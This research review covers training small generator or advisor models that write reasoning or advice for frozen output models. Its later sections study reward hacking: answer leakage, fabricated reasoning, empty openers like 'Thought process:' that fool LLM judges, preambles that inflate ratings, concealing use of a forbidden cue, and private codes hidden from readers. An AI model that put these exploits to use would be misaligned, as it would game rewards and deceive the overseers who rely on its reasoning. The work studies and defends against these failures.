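A much smaller generator that was given the solution wrote better training material than DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights. The advantage was clearest with 1,000 examples. With 17,000 examples, it was one problem out of 30 on the maths competition for both sizes of student.

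A teacher trained without the KL term learned to repeat the solution. Students fine-tuned on its output averaged 34.1, worse than the 39.2 of a student with no fine-tuning. Removing only the single-token terms gave a student average of 47.4, and the teacher's explanations grew to almost twice the length of DeepSeek-R1's.

Cetin and colleagues also tested the reward itself before the reinforcement learning. They had the teacher write 16 explanations for every problem, ranked each set by reward and trained 16 students, each on the explanations from one rank. Students trained on higher-ranked explanations tended to score higher, with a correlation above 0.89. So a fixed model's score can be used to pick out explanations that other models learn well from, at least on average over thousands of problems.

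### Advice for closed models

Asawa and colleagues trained small Qwen models to write advice for closed GPT and Gemini models, whose weights they could not change. The advisor reads the task and writes advice, the output model reads both and responds, and GRPO updates the advisor using the response's score.

Asawa and colleagues varied this design for harder tasks. For tax returns, the output model first attempts the calculation, the advisor comments on the attempt, and the output model revises its answer. For software repairs, the advisor writes new advice after every five actions. A successful repair receives a reward between 0.5 and 1, higher for fewer steps, and a failed one receives 0. The translation task is from Kalamang, a language with very little written material, and is scored from 0 to 100.

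| Task | Output model | Alone | Untrained advisor | Trained advisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax returns, correct | GPT-4.1 mini | 64.8% | 52.0% | 76.8% |
| Kalamang translation, score | GPT-4o mini | 33.1 | 33.2 | 45.8 |
| Software repairs, solved | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.2% | 52.6% | 61.2% |
| Software repairs, average steps | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19.1 | 13.7 | 14.4 |

Advice from an untrained advisor worsened results on two of the three tasks. On the tax returns, accuracy fell by 13 points, even though the output model got the same second attempt as it did with the trained advisor. The second attempt alone therefore does not explain the trained advisor's gain. The tax test has only 25 questions, so the size of that gain is uncertain.

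Asawa and colleagues also compared the advisors with GEPA, a program that searches for one good prompt to use on every question. With GEPA's prompt, the output model scored 58.4% on the tax returns and 33.0 on translation, no better than it did alone on either task.

The advisors did best at learning what individual users wanted. In one version of the review-writing task, each of five users had a hidden preference for review length. The trained advisor scored 0.94 out of a possible 1, more than GPT-4o mini scored with all the users' preferences written in its prompt. For one user, who preferred 10-word reviews, the advisor recommended 500 to 600 words early in training and 8 to 10 words by the end.

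This example also limits what the results show about reasoning, because the advisor passed on a fact about the user that was stored in its weights and that GPT-4o mini couldn't have known. Some of the translation gain may have a similar source, since Asawa and colleagues describe the advice as filling in knowledge that GPT-4o mini lacked. In software repair, the advisor got better at choosing the next step. Before training, it wrote a long plan with a suggested fix for a bug, and afterwards it gave one command to search the code for the relevant word.

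Later systems change either what the small advisor model writes or how it learns. *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* replaces reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning. After each attempt, it identifies which strategy and advice would have made the frozen model succeed, and trains the advisor on those. The advisor therefore has a target to imitate even for failed attempts, which filtering for successes would discard.

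*RLPE* (2026) uses GRPO to train an advisor that writes whole prompts. The reward for each prompt is the output model's average accuracy when it applies that prompt to a set of questions. Because the same prompt is used for every question in the set, it can only describe a method, not the working for a particular question. *RLPE* also removes questions that the output model always gets right or always gets wrong, whatever the prompt, because accuracy on them is the same for good and bad prompts.

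*AdviSD* (2026) lets the advisor stay silent. In one recorded booking task, the advisor gave recommendations on six of 13 turns, and the output model made a booking within the user's budget. Without the advice, the model asked which class the user preferred and never made the booking.

### A frozen partner that writes part of the reasoning

In tandem training, the fixed model helps write the reasoning instead of only reading it. A trainable model (the senior) and a frozen one (the junior) write a single solution together. At the start of each word, a coin flip determines which model writes it. A checker scores the final answer, and the update changes only the senior. Because the junior may take over at any word, the senior does best by writing text that the junior can continue correctly.

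West, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *Tandem Training for Language Models*, first tried this with Llama 2 models on GSM8K. Their senior had learned from its training data to repeat every calculation between double angle brackets, a notation the junior didn't use. They trained the senior only on the correct joint solutions. Its use of the notation fell from 99% to zero within 20 updates. When working alone, the senior remained more accurate than the junior, which scored 24%.

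Jiao, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, scaled the method up to competition maths with GRPO. Both partners start as the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, so the senior becomes better than the junior only through training. They tested each senior alone and taking turns with the junior, this time switching after every reasoning step instead of at random words. The scores are the chance that at least one of four attempts is right, averaged over four test sets.

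| Training method | Senior alone | Taking turns with the junior | Share of solo score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 55.6% | 52.4% | 94.3% |
| GRPO with KL penalty of 0.001 | 55.2% | 52.1% | 94.3% |
| GRPO with KL penalty of 0.1 | 50.2% | 49.2% | 98.0% |
| Tandem | 54.9% | 54.7% | 99.8% |

The tandem senior's score barely drops when an untrained model writes every other step. Its 2.3-point lead over ordinary GRPO is modest, given that each score has a standard error of about two points. However, all the methods were tested on the same problems, so the comparison is more precise than the separate errors suggest.

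The rows with a KL penalty are relevant to the fixed-$F$ design because the penalty keeps the senior's word choices close to those of the junior, which is also the starting model. A strong penalty lowered accuracy by five points and still produced the worst shared score. Keeping a generator similar to the fixed model is evidently not enough to make it write text that the fixed model can use.

Jiao and colleagues also measured how well the junior predicts the senior's reasoning. The junior's average surprise per token was 0.118 with the tandem senior and 0.129 with the ordinary one. But it was 0.114 with an ordinary senior trained for only as many steps as the tandem one, so shorter training might explain the difference. The ordinary senior was less accurate at that stage.

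A good shared score doesn't prove that the junior followed the senior's reasoning. As Jiao and colleagues acknowledge, the pair could also succeed because they divided the work, corrected each other's errors or solved parts of the problem independently.

### How the systems compare

| System | Gain over the fixed model alone | Compared with training a single model | Tested with a different output model |
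|---|---|---|---|
| Gurung and Lapata | Judges preferred its chapters 76.5% of the time | Only with supervised fine-tuning, which overfitted | No |
| Cetin and colleagues | Not measured, because the students trained on the explanations | Yes, but on different data | A larger student, also after fine-tuning |
| Asawa and colleagues | 12 points on tax returns, 12.7 on translation, none on maths | Yes, on translation | Yes, on several tasks |
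| Jiao and colleagues | The senior alone beat it on all four test sets | Yes: about equal alone, better when sharing | No |

These gains are measured on different scales, and only the story planner and advisor experiments tested how a trained generator affects an unchanged output model. In both, most of the clear gains came from tasks where the generator could supply something the output model lacked. Asawa and colleagues found no significant improvement when they trained a 7-billion-weight Qwen advisor for GPT-4o mini on competition maths, the closest of their tasks to the pens example.

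Their explanation, that the strongest models already know so much maths that an advisor has nothing to add, seems incomplete. Reinforcement learning raises the maths scores of single models of this size, as Xiong and colleagues found with a Qwen model trained on maths text, so the advisor probably had something to learn. Perhaps a weaker model's improved reasoning is of little use to a stronger one. A fairer test would use a maths generator at least as strong as its output model.

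### Against training one model for both jobs

The most direct comparison uses Kalamang translation with open models. Asawa and colleagues trained a 3-billion-weight advisor for a fixed 7-billion-weight model, and separately trained the larger model with the same settings. The untrained larger model scored 31.2. Advice raised this to 39.0 and direct training raised it to 42.4. The advisor achieved about 70% of the gain from direct training. Both scores were still rising when training stopped, so the gap might have changed with more training. Advice also requires running two models for every answer.

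In contrast, Cetin and colleagues report that direct reinforcement learning raised a 7-billion-weight model's average only from 39.2 to 40.8, while fine-tuning on the teacher's explanations raised it to 49.5. But direct training used a much smaller set of problems. The teacher also started from examples written by DeepSeek-R1, so its advantage doesn't come only from splitting the roles.

Their test on an arithmetic puzzle, where a few given numbers must be combined to reach a target, is better matched. The teacher had no training on such puzzles and wrote explanations for 16,000 of them. A student fine-tuned on these explanations scored higher than the 50.8% reached by direct reinforcement learning on the puzzles. However, the student again had to be fine-tuned, and the teacher again had the solutions.

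The story planner lacks the matching experiment, which would use reinforcement learning to train one model to both plan and write the chapter. In experiments by Viteri and colleagues, training the answering half directly added only a few points on average. This suggests that freezing it may reduce performance only modestly, but their two halves shared weights.

### A different output model

A generator trained against one model might learn habits that help only that model. Asawa and colleagues tested this by attaching the trained advisors to other models without further training.

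| Task | Trained with | Moved to | Alone | With advisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax returns, correct | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-5.2 | 67.2% | 85.6% |
| Translation, score | GPT-4o mini | GPT-5 | 46.2 | 47.8 |
| Translation, score | GPT-4o mini | Claude 4.5 Haiku | 40.2 | 45.1 |
| Review length, reward | GPT-4o mini | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.433 | 0.836 |
| Software repairs, average steps | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3 Pro | 31.7 | 26.3 |
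| Software repairs, average steps | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5 | 8.1 | 7.1 |

The advisors helped in every case, even when transferred to a model from another company. The paper's abstract reports a 24.6% cut in steps for Gemini 3 Pro, but the detailed figures give 17%. The 24.6% figure matches the result for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model used in training.

Most of the gains shrink when the advisor is moved to a different model. Asawa and colleagues attribute this partly to advice that had become tailored to the original model and partly to stronger models having less room to improve. The translation scores fit the second explanation, since models that did better without advice gained less from it. The advisor added 12.7 points for GPT-4o mini, 4.9 for Claude 4.5 Haiku and 1.6 for GPT-5. The tax returns are an exception, because GPT-5.2 gained more from the advice than GPT-4.1 mini did (18.4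 points against 12), although it was hardly better without advice.

Successful transfer means the advice isn't just a set of tricks that work on only one model. But much of it is advice that any capable model can follow, such as an instruction to write a ten-word review or search for a particular term. These experiments don't show whether a long chain of mathematical reasoning transfers as easily. Jiao and colleagues paired their senior only with its own starting model as the junior, and they suggest training with a pool of different juniors as future work.

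### How far the output model limits the result

Several results suggest that real systems run into limits like the 0.95 in the pens example. With its advisor, GPT-4o mini scored 45.8 on translation, still slightly below GPT-5's score without advice.

In software repair, the advisor made Gemini 2.5 Flash faster at problems it could already solve, cutting the average from 19.1 steps to 14.4, but the share of problems solved didn't change. The saved steps added about 0.06 in reward for each successful repair. Over the whole test, they added roughly as much reward as solving two more of the 49 problems would have.

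Before training, Asawa and colleagues removed every problem that Gemini 2.5 Flash, the output model, could not solve in five unaided attempts. This left 56 of 100 problems that GRPO could learn from. The output model's starting ability therefore determines which problems the generator learns from, as well as how well the pair can do.

Asawa and colleagues also tried a version in which the output model decided when to call the advisor for guidance, which should have saved computation. The output model almost never called it, and training could not correct this because it changed only the advisor.

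It's harder to say how much a stronger output model would help during training, because none of the four studies in the comparison table trained the same generator against output models of several strengths on one task. Gurung and Lapata changed the size of both models at once, and Asawa and colleagues used different output models for different tasks. Asawa and colleagues also changed the generator alone. On translation, GPT-4o mini scored 42.5 with a Llama advisor with 8 billion weights and 45.8 with the Qwen advisor.

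## How can the generator earn reward without reasoning better?

The output model caps the reward a generator can earn, but the generator can reach that cap without reasoning well. Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without doing what the trainer wanted to encourage. For example, if every rise in the answer's probability is rewarded, a generator can earn more by writing a misleading line and then correcting it. Even when the reward depends only on the final output, the generator can give $F$ the answer, find wording that happens to sway $F$, steer $F$ towards output that pleases a rater, or pass $F$ information that a human reader can't see.

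### Handing over the answer

In the pens example, correct working starts out six times as common as the bare answer, but $F$ succeeds slightly more often after the bare answer (95% against 90%). That small advantage compounds with each round of exact selection, so after $n$ rounds

$$\frac{\text{share of bare answers}}{\text{share of correct working}}=\frac{0.05}{0.30}\times\left(\frac{0.95}{0.90}\right)^{n}.$$

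This ratio passes 1 when $n$ exceeds ln 6 / ln(0.95/0.90), or 33.1, so the bare answer overtakes correct working after 34 rounds. The number of rounds depends heavily on the gap between the two success rates. If $F$ succeeded 91% of the time after the bare answer, overtaking would take 163 rounds, and if the rates were equal, it would never happen. Singh and colleagues ran three rounds on maths problems, far too few for a gap this small to matter. Policy-gradient training often takes hundreds of steps, so a small advantage has more time to build up.

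An obvious reply is that answer leakage is a problem mainly on easy questions, like the 18 pens problem, where nobody needed the reasoning anyway. On a hard question, a generator can't state the right answer until it has worked it out, and it can do only so much calculation before it writes its first word. If it skips the working, it will mostly give wrong answers and lose reward. If it writes out the working and then states the result, $F$ may copy only the last line, but the working still produced that line.

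I̲t̲ is a good argument for open-ended hard problems, but it has exceptions.

 

Some questions are easy enough for the generator to answer without writing anything down. *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, an essay on whether chains of thought reflect a model's real reasoning, describes the reasoning and the answer in such cases as two separate reports of something the model already knew after reading the question. With a separate output model $F$, the answer has to pass through the generator's text, but the generator can write just the answer, such as "£12", and still earn the reward.

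A generator that is given a hint also doesn't need to work out the answer, which is why Cetin and colleagues needed a penalty to stop their teacher models from repeating the solution.

Questions with few possible answers are a third exception, because guesses succeed often enough for training to reinforce them. If a generator guesses among five options, at least one of eight samples will be right 83% of the time, compared with 0.8% if it guesses among 1,000 plausible numbers. A policy gradient then makes the lucky guess more probable for that question, and after several passes over the training set the generator may have memorised the answer. Testing on new questions can detect this memorisation, since the generator has no stored answers for them, but it won't detect leakage on questions that the generator finds easy.

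A generator that already knows the answer can write plausible working to fit it, so requiring some working doesn't solve the problem. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls this fabricated reasoning. Real and fabricated derivations earn the same reward if both lead to the right answer, so training favours whichever takes less computation or earns reward more reliably. According to the survey, the problem persists even when trainers score each step.

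A better test is to change the question. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, reward reasoning that helps a simulator predict what the model would output for altered inputs. They designed the method to make reasoning more faithful, partly so that monitors can detect reliance on irrelevant cues, but it could also expose leakage. Suppose the simulator has to predict the system's answer for 24 pens. The full working for 18 pens shows how to get £16, while "£12" alone doesn't. The trainer would need to subtract what the simulator can predict without the reasoning, since a capable simulator could work out the price of 24 pens by itself. Fabricated working that uses a valid general method would also pass.

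The trainer can also filter out the final answer before $F$ reads the text. The remaining reasoning, such as "Eighteen pens make six lots at £2 each", still helps $F$, which has to do the last multiplication itself. But the filter would also have to catch rewordings like "a dozen pounds" and "half of £24", and on a yes-or-no question almost any useful argument reveals the answer.

### Exploiting the output model's quirks

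Language models respond to features of a text that have nothing to do with whether its reasoning is sound. Because the answering model $F$ is fixed, a phrase that sways it at the start of training still sways it at the end, so each update to the generator can build on the last. If $F$ were also being trained, training could correct responses that led to wrong answers.

Confident phrasing is a simple case. Suppose the generator states a total that is right with probability $p$. $F$ accepts it with probability $a$, and otherwise solves the problem itself, succeeding with probability $u$ whether or not the generator was right. The overall success rate is

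$$ap+(1-a)u.$$

Anything that raises $a$ therefore raises the reward whenever $p$ is larger than $u$. For example, the generator might learn to state every total confidently, including the wrong ones. If this moves $a$ from 0.80 to 0.95, with $p$ at 0.70 and $u$ at 0.20, the success rate rises from 0.60 to 0.675. The generator is no more accurate than before, and when it is wrong, $F$ now gives the right answer 1% of the time instead of 4%.

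Inputs that look meaningless to a person can also steer a model's output. *Intriguing properties of language models* describes such prompts, which were found by automated search and consist mostly of punctuation and rare nouns.

Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, and a correspondent disagreed in online comments about whether a generator would find such inputs during ordinary training. They were discussing a trained planner that writes for a frozen one. The correspondent thought the trained planner was unlikely to gain much by exploiting the frozen one in a single step, and argued that if its job is to convey information accurately, human-readable text is probably the best way to convey more than 99% of it. Demski was less sure. He replied that it depends on the size of the step, how vulnerable language models are to adversarial inputs (inputs that push a model into unintended behaviour)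 and how easy those inputs are to find. If they are plentiful and have many different effects, the trained planner could come across useful ones without anyone steering it towards them. He added that experiments could settle the matter.

One training run supports Demski's concern, although the exploited model was a judge, not an output model. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the run, in which a fixed 72-billion-parameter Qwen model judged whether responses matched a reference answer. The model in training collapsed into writing only openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", and the judge kept rewarding it, though nobody had directed the model towards these phrases.

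Zhao and colleagues then tried ten such empty responses on other judges. The table shows how often each judge accepted them on questions from a range of subjects.

| Judge | "Thought process:" | Average of ten empty responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 73.0% | 66.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 67.0% | 51.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 11.7% | 9.0% |
| GPT-4o | 28.9% | 10.4% |
| o1 | 3.4% | 0.9% |
| Claude 4 | 0.5% | 0.7% |

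The weakness is widespread, but its severity varies greatly between models. The larger Qwen model did much worse than the smaller one, and the two strongest commercial models were hardly affected on these questions. But on a second set of questions, o1 accepted "Thought process:" 10.8% of the time.

The same trick would fail against an exact-match check in the pens example, because $F$ would still have to output £12. But if a model judge scores $F$'s output, the generator could learn to make $F$ write the empty opener.

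To look for quirks, a trainer can attach the reasoning for one question to a different question. A calculation about pens shouldn't help $F$ solve a problem about trains, so if it does, something other than the calculation is helping. This test won't detect confident phrasing that helps only when the total is also right. To detect that, the trainer can restate the same facts neutrally and measure how much $F$'s success rate changes.

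Zhao and colleagues fixed their judges by retraining them on 160,000 ordinary training examples plus 20,000 model-written solutions, each cut to its first sentence and labelled as wrong. The retrained 7-billion-weight judge accepted none of the empty responses on the questions in the table, and still agreed closely with human judgements. The 32-billion-weight version did slightly less well, accepting a lone comma 5.1% of the time on the second set. Removing the question from the judge's prompt also helped a lot, but majority voting and asking the judge to reason first did not reliably help. Retraining $F$ itself is harder, because the trainer may not have its weights, and each repair would create a new $F$ with its own quirks.

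### Pleasing the rater

When the reward is a rating, the generator can earn more by making $F$'s output more attractive to the rater. Alazraki, Tan and colleagues (2025) did this deliberately in *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning*, using a system with the same structure as the fixed-$F$ design. A small model reads a question and writes a preamble, a set of instructions for answering it. A frozen model reads the preamble and the question and writes a response. A judge, Command R+, rates the response from 1 to 10 without seeing the preamble, and only the small model is trained on the rating.

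On a benchmark of open-ended questions, ratings rose for all three frozen models:

| Frozen model | Without preambles | With trained preambles |
|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 7.29 | 7.93 |
| Command R | 7.83 | 8.18 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8.06 | 8.22 |

The responses did not improve along with the judge's ratings. Across the maths and reasoning questions, the models were right 45.9% of the time without preambles and 44.2% with them. People who rated Command R7B's responses without knowing which were which gave averages of 6.22 without preambles and 6.24 with them, a difference of 0.02 points compared with the judge's 0.64. Alazraki and colleagues suspect that layout alone may explain the higher ratings for maths and reasoning, because the preambles led the frozen models to set out their reasoning in separate paragraphs with clear headings.

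The manipulation was hard to spot in the output. Annotators who knew about the possible attacks flagged 14% of the responses written with preambles and 12% of the ordinary ones. A filter for improbable wording missed 90% of the responses written with preambles. Both checks covered only the responses. Someone reading the preambles would have noticed that the Llama generator kept repeating the same phrases, but the Command models' preambles mostly looked like ordinary plans for an answer.

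A rating can also reward a misleading account of where an answer came from. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, gave Llama 3.1 8B multiple-choice maths problems with the solution in the prompt and told it not to use the solution. Accuracy was 18.1 percentage points higher than when the prompt contained an unrelated solution, but the share of explanations that mentioned using the provided solution was only 1.6 points higher.

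A reward model, a network trained to predict human preferences, scores the explanation without access to what produced the answer. It gives high scores to correct answers and lower ones to explanations that admit breaking the rule, so the generator can earn more reward by hiding a violation. When Ferreira and colleagues used a reward model to pick the best of 16 responses, accuracy rose from 75.2% to 93.6% and admissions fell from 2.7% to 1.7%. Much of the rise in accuracy reflects better selection in general, since the advantage from having the solution in view shrank slightly, from 18.8 points to 15.0.

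They also trained the model on preference pairs chosen by each of two reward models. In a second task, the model filled a gap in a sentence with "his" or "her", under instructions not to rely on stereotypes about the person's job. The table shows how often the answer depended on the forbidden cue with no mention of this in the explanation, judged by the majority of 16 samples.

| Training | Maths problems | Pronouns |
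|---|---|---|
| None | 27.2% | 14.1% |
| Smaller reward model | 34.0% | 9.8% |
| Smaller reward model with disclaimers | 31.6% | 3.9% |
| Larger reward model | 33.9% | 25.0% |
| Larger reward model with disclaimers | 32.5% | 11.7% |

Training made concealment more common in three of the four cases. In the fourth, the pronoun task with the smaller reward model, it became less common, so the effect depends on what a particular reward model scores low.

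Ferreira and colleagues devised the disclaimers as a defence. They removed the cue, ran the model again and checked whether a correct or stereotypical answer disappeared. If it did, they added a sentence to the original response admitting that the model had used the cue, and the reward model scored the longer version. This helped a lot with pronouns and only a little with maths. It also requires knowing in advance which cue to remove. In these experiments one model wrote both the explanation and the answer, but a rater who sees only $F$'s output would also miss a cue that the output doesn't mention, and a generator could instruct $F$ to leave the source out.

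Another defence is to warn the judge about its biases. A widely used judging prompt, reprinted in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), tells the judge to ignore the responses' length and order and the assistants' names, but it doesn't mention headings or layout. Such a prompt can cover only the biases its writers know about, so training will still reward responses that exploit the ones they missed.

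### Private codes

A code is useful only if the output model can decode it. If the output model were also learning, the two models could develop a code together, because training would reward the generator for using it and the output model for responding to it. Freezing $F$ prevents this, so the generator can use only the reactions that $F$ already has.

This is a real limit, but $F$ already reacts to text in a vast number of ways, and nobody has a list of them. In a comment on *o1 is a bad idea*, his post about OpenAI's first reasoning model, Demski suggests that language models are sensitive to patterns people can't read even before any training on reasoning. Training then encourages whatever patterns lead to the right answer, whether or not people can read them. Rewarding text for being understandable doesn't help much, because a text can make sense and still contain a pattern people can't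 read.

Readable instructions can have effects a reader wouldn't expect. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) used GEPA, the prompt-search program, to improve a fixed model's instructions under rewards with deliberate loopholes. The instructions usually described the exploit in plain English, but in a few cases the exploit partly survived after another model had removed its description. One leftover line told the fixed model to use jargon such as "Quantum" and "Surveillance", which tended to make it endorse users' delusions. A careful reader might have found that line suspicious, but it doesn't mention delusions. Biddulph and Carroll never saw a completely unreadable prompt, which fits the view of Demski's correspondent. However, a language model wrote those prompts in a few large revisions, so the search was unlikely to reach the odd strings that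 many small weight updates might find.

### When the reward rises and quality falls

Over-optimisation is what happens when training continues past the point where a higher reward means better work. In the pens example, take the share of correct working as the true measure of quality. Repeated exact selection then gives:

| Rounds | Correct working | Bare answer | $F$'s success rate | KL distance from the start |
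|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0% | 5.0% | 0.503 | 0 |
| 1 | 53.7% | 9.5% | 0.706 | 0.22 |
| 6 | 80.6% | 18.6% | 0.905 | 1.01 |
| 34 | 48.8% | 51.2% | 0.926 | 1.43 |
| 100 | 2.6% | 97.4% | 0.949 | 2.83 |

For six rounds, reward and quality rise together because selection mostly removes slips and irrelevant text. After that, the reward gains only about 0.04 more, while correct working almost disappears. Someone watching only the reward would see slow, steady progress throughout.

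Biddulph and Carroll could measure both the measured reward and the true reward because they had built the loopholes themselves. In one of their tasks, the fixed model linked words into a chain and then criticised its own work. A grader lowered the score for any flaws the criticism mentioned, so the measured reward favoured confident claims of success. When they removed the exploiting instructions from the optimised prompts, the measured reward generally fell and the true reward rose. Trainers usually can't measure the true reward, so they need an occasional independent check, such as the blind human ratings that Alazraki and colleagues collected.

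### How well general defences work

In the pens example, a strong enough KL penalty keeps correct working more likely than a bare answer, but only because the starting generator was already more likely to write correct working. If it had been more likely to write bare answers, the same penalty would have made it harder to train the generator to stop leaking the answer.

The right strength for the penalty depends on the scale of the reward. Alazraki and colleagues used a $\beta$ of 0.03 with ratings from 1 to 10. Their loss for a pair of preambles reaches zero when the difference in rating equals $\beta$ times the difference in log-ratio to the starting model. If one preamble is rated one point higher, the loss reaches zero when its probability relative to the other has grown by a factor of $e^{1/0.03}$, or about $3\times10^{14}$, since the start of training. They chose this weak penalty because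 the preambles only had to work on the frozen model and didn't have to read well. Jiao and colleagues found that a stronger penalty can lower accuracy.

Trainers can also monitor KL distance for warning signs. It surged when the model trained by Zhao and colleagues collapsed into empty openers. Slow leakage is harder to detect this way. In the pens example, the distance grows by only 0.42 between rounds 6 and 34, less than in the first six rounds.

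Length limits discourage some exploits and encourage others. A maximum length leaves less room to hide information or persuade a rater at length. But if the limit is too short for the working, the generator can still give a bare answer such as "£12". A maximum also can't rule out private codes. Picking one of four options takes only two bits of information, which the generator could convey by choosing between four ordinary phrasings if $F$ already reacted differently to each. A minimum length would have stopped the collapse into empty openers, where responses fell below 30 tokens, but the generator could meet it with padding or fabricated working.

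Rotating among several output models reduces the reward the generator can earn by exploiting the quirks of any one of them. Suppose a phrase raises one model's success rate by 0.20 and lowers the rates of three others by 0.05 each. Training against the first model alone strongly favours the phrase, but training against all four in turn gives an average gain of only 0.0125. Alternatively, the trainer can hold one model out of training and watch for a growing gap between its success rate and the training model's. The held-out model has to stay out of every decision, because if the trainer keeps choosing whichever version of the generator scores best with it, the selection will also favour versions that exploit its quirks.

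Neither method works when the models share a weakness. The string "Thought process:" fooled judges from several companies. The preambles of Alazraki and colleagues raised ratings from three judges not used in training by 0.31 to 0.49 points. Most of the preambles also worked with frozen models other than the one used in training. Rotation doesn't reduce leakage, since any competent model can copy "£12". It may make leakage worse, because a mixed group of models can use a bare answer more easily than a long derivation.

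If another model paraphrases the reasoning before $F$ reads it, information that depends on exact phrasing should disappear while the meaning survives. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Anthropic, 2023) used paraphrasing and inserted mistakes to test how models' answers changed when their reasoning did. For a fixed $F$, the equivalent test is whether its success rate drops when the reasoning is paraphrased. A drop wouldn't prove that the reasoning contained a code, because the paraphraser may have garbled a calculation. Trainers can also reward reasoning that remains useful after paraphrasing, as Demski suggests.

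Demski points out that how well paraphrasing removes hidden patterns depends heavily on the paraphraser, which needs a wide enough range of alternative wordings to scramble them and must not be steerable by the text it rewrites. A paraphraser that keeps the meaning also keeps every exploit that works through meaning. For example, "twelve pounds" conveys the same amount as "£12", and an instruction to add impressive headings is just as effective in other words.

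## Does the split keep the reasoning readable and honest?

Although paraphrasing can scramble a hidden code, it can't show whether the plain meaning of the reasoning accurately describes how the generator reached its answer. Supervising a model by reading its reasoning depends on that accuracy, which is easy to confuse with other properties.

Reasoning is *sufficient* if the output model $F$ can get the answer from it with the question hidden. $F$ *depends* on the reasoning if changing the text changes the answer. The reasoning is *faithful* if it reflects how the generator $G$ actually reached its conclusion. The pens problem shows how these come apart:

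| Reasoning | Sufficient? | Does $F$ depend on it? | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct working that $G$ needed to reach £12; $F$ sees only the reasoning | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same text, but $G$ already knew the answer and made up working to fit | Yes | Yes | No |
| "Divide by the pack size and multiply by the price", which is what $G$ did; $F$ also sees the question | No | Yes | Yes |
| Correct working that $G$ needed; $F$ sees the question and can solve it alone | Yes | No | Yes |

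$F$ may well answer £12 in all four cases, in which case they all get the same reward. A trainer can test for sufficiency by hiding the question and for dependence by altering the text. Faithfulness is harder to test. *Measuring and Improving the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* notes that researchers have no ground-truth signal for it, so they look for signs of unfaithfulness, such as a model ignoring its own stated reasoning.

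Much of the research on "unfaithful" reasoning therefore tests only whether the answer is a function of the written text alone, as *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* points out. A model could fail this test even though its reasoning is honest, if the text accurately records a process that also determined the answer directly, and dishonest reasoning could pass if the text gives one reason for the answer while secretly conveying another.

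In a single model, a conclusion can pass from the layers that read the question straight to the answer, regardless of the text in between. With a separate output model, anything $G$ works out has to go through the text to reach $F$. But the text can still be wrong about how $G$ worked it out. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) gives an example where the question is whether the product of the two smallest primes is greater than their sum. The chain of thought gives the product as 6 and the sum of 2 and 3 as 23, then concludes that 6 is greater than 5. The 5 is right, but it can't have come from the written step. Splitting the models wouldn't fix this, because $G$ writes both the faulty step and the conclusion before $F$ reads anything.

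The split also doesn't stop $G$ from calculating without showing its work. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes models that write meaningless filler while they compute internally, and tests its detection methods on models trained to have such faults. Filler alone would give $F$ no information, but $G$ could use it as extra computing time and then write "£12".

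### Answering from the reasoning alone

Viteri and colleagues designed their system to make the reasoning sufficient for producing the answer. Hiding the question from the answering half lowered accuracy by only a few points on average, so the reasoning usually contained most of what that half needed. But the answering half learned along with the generator, so they never trained against a fixed $F$.

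Training also made some of the reasoning easier to check. On sums of fifteen numbers, Llama 3.1 8B at first listed the numbers and gave a wrong total. After training, it wrote out a running total that readers can verify step by step (1 + 47 = 48, 48 + 35 = 83, and so on to 761). The method didn't always work, though. Viteri and colleagues also trained Qwen3 4B, which improved from 13.0% to 71.6% on GSM8K but only from zero to 0.5% on the sums.

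The running total ends with "The answer is 761", and a sample solution to a GSM8K problem about frogs ends by stating the result, 108 pounds. The answering half could copy the last number and ignore the rest, so sufficiency is a weak requirement on questions with short answers.

In the Wikipedia task, the model read 200 tokens of an article, wrote up to 50 tokens of its own, and then predicted the article's next 100 tokens from those 50. In an example about cell death, the trained model wrote a short summary of the passage, while the untrained one commented on its style. The summary is readable and helps with the prediction, but it contains hardly any reasoning that could be faithful or unfaithful.

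### Corrupting the reasoning

Viteri and colleagues tested how much the answer depended on the reasoning by damaging the reasoning and measuring how far the probability of the right answer fell. They compared two models with the same training settings, except that one answered from the reasoning alone and the other could also see the question. The table shows how much further the log-probability fell for the model that answered from the reasoning alone, in nats (units of natural logarithm). Each cell for a type of damage is an average over 1,024 Wikipedia passages.

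| Share of reasoning damaged | Tokens deleted at random | Beginning cut | End cut | Digits replaced | Mean of five types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.459 | −0.009 | 0.254 | 0.016 | 0.235 |
| 40% | 0.836 | 0.121 | 0.368 | 0.025 | 0.440 |
| 60% | 1.002 | 0.284 | 0.596 | 0.035 | 0.592 |
| 80% | 1.069 | 0.622 | 1.020 | 0.038 | 0.766 |
| 100% | 1.263 | 1.262 | 1.258 | 0.039 | 0.981 |

The fifth type, replacing characters at random, had effects almost as large as those of deletion. A gap of 0.981 nats means the probability fell by a further factor of about 2.7. Replacing digits made little difference, presumably because encyclopaedia prose contains few digits.

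The answer does depend on the reasoning, as Viteri and colleagues conclude from this, but mostly because they hid the question. When all the reasoning is removed, one model has nothing to work from and the other still has 200 tokens of the article, so a large gap is almost guaranteed. The test confirms that hiding the question creates dependence, but it gives much less evidence about whether training made the reasoning better or more honest.

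Results vary more on questions with definite answers. The figures here are the extra percentage points of accuracy lost by the model that couldn't see the question, averaged over the five levels of damage.

| Test | All types of damage | Beginning cut | End cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 25.0 | 43.9 | 6.9 |
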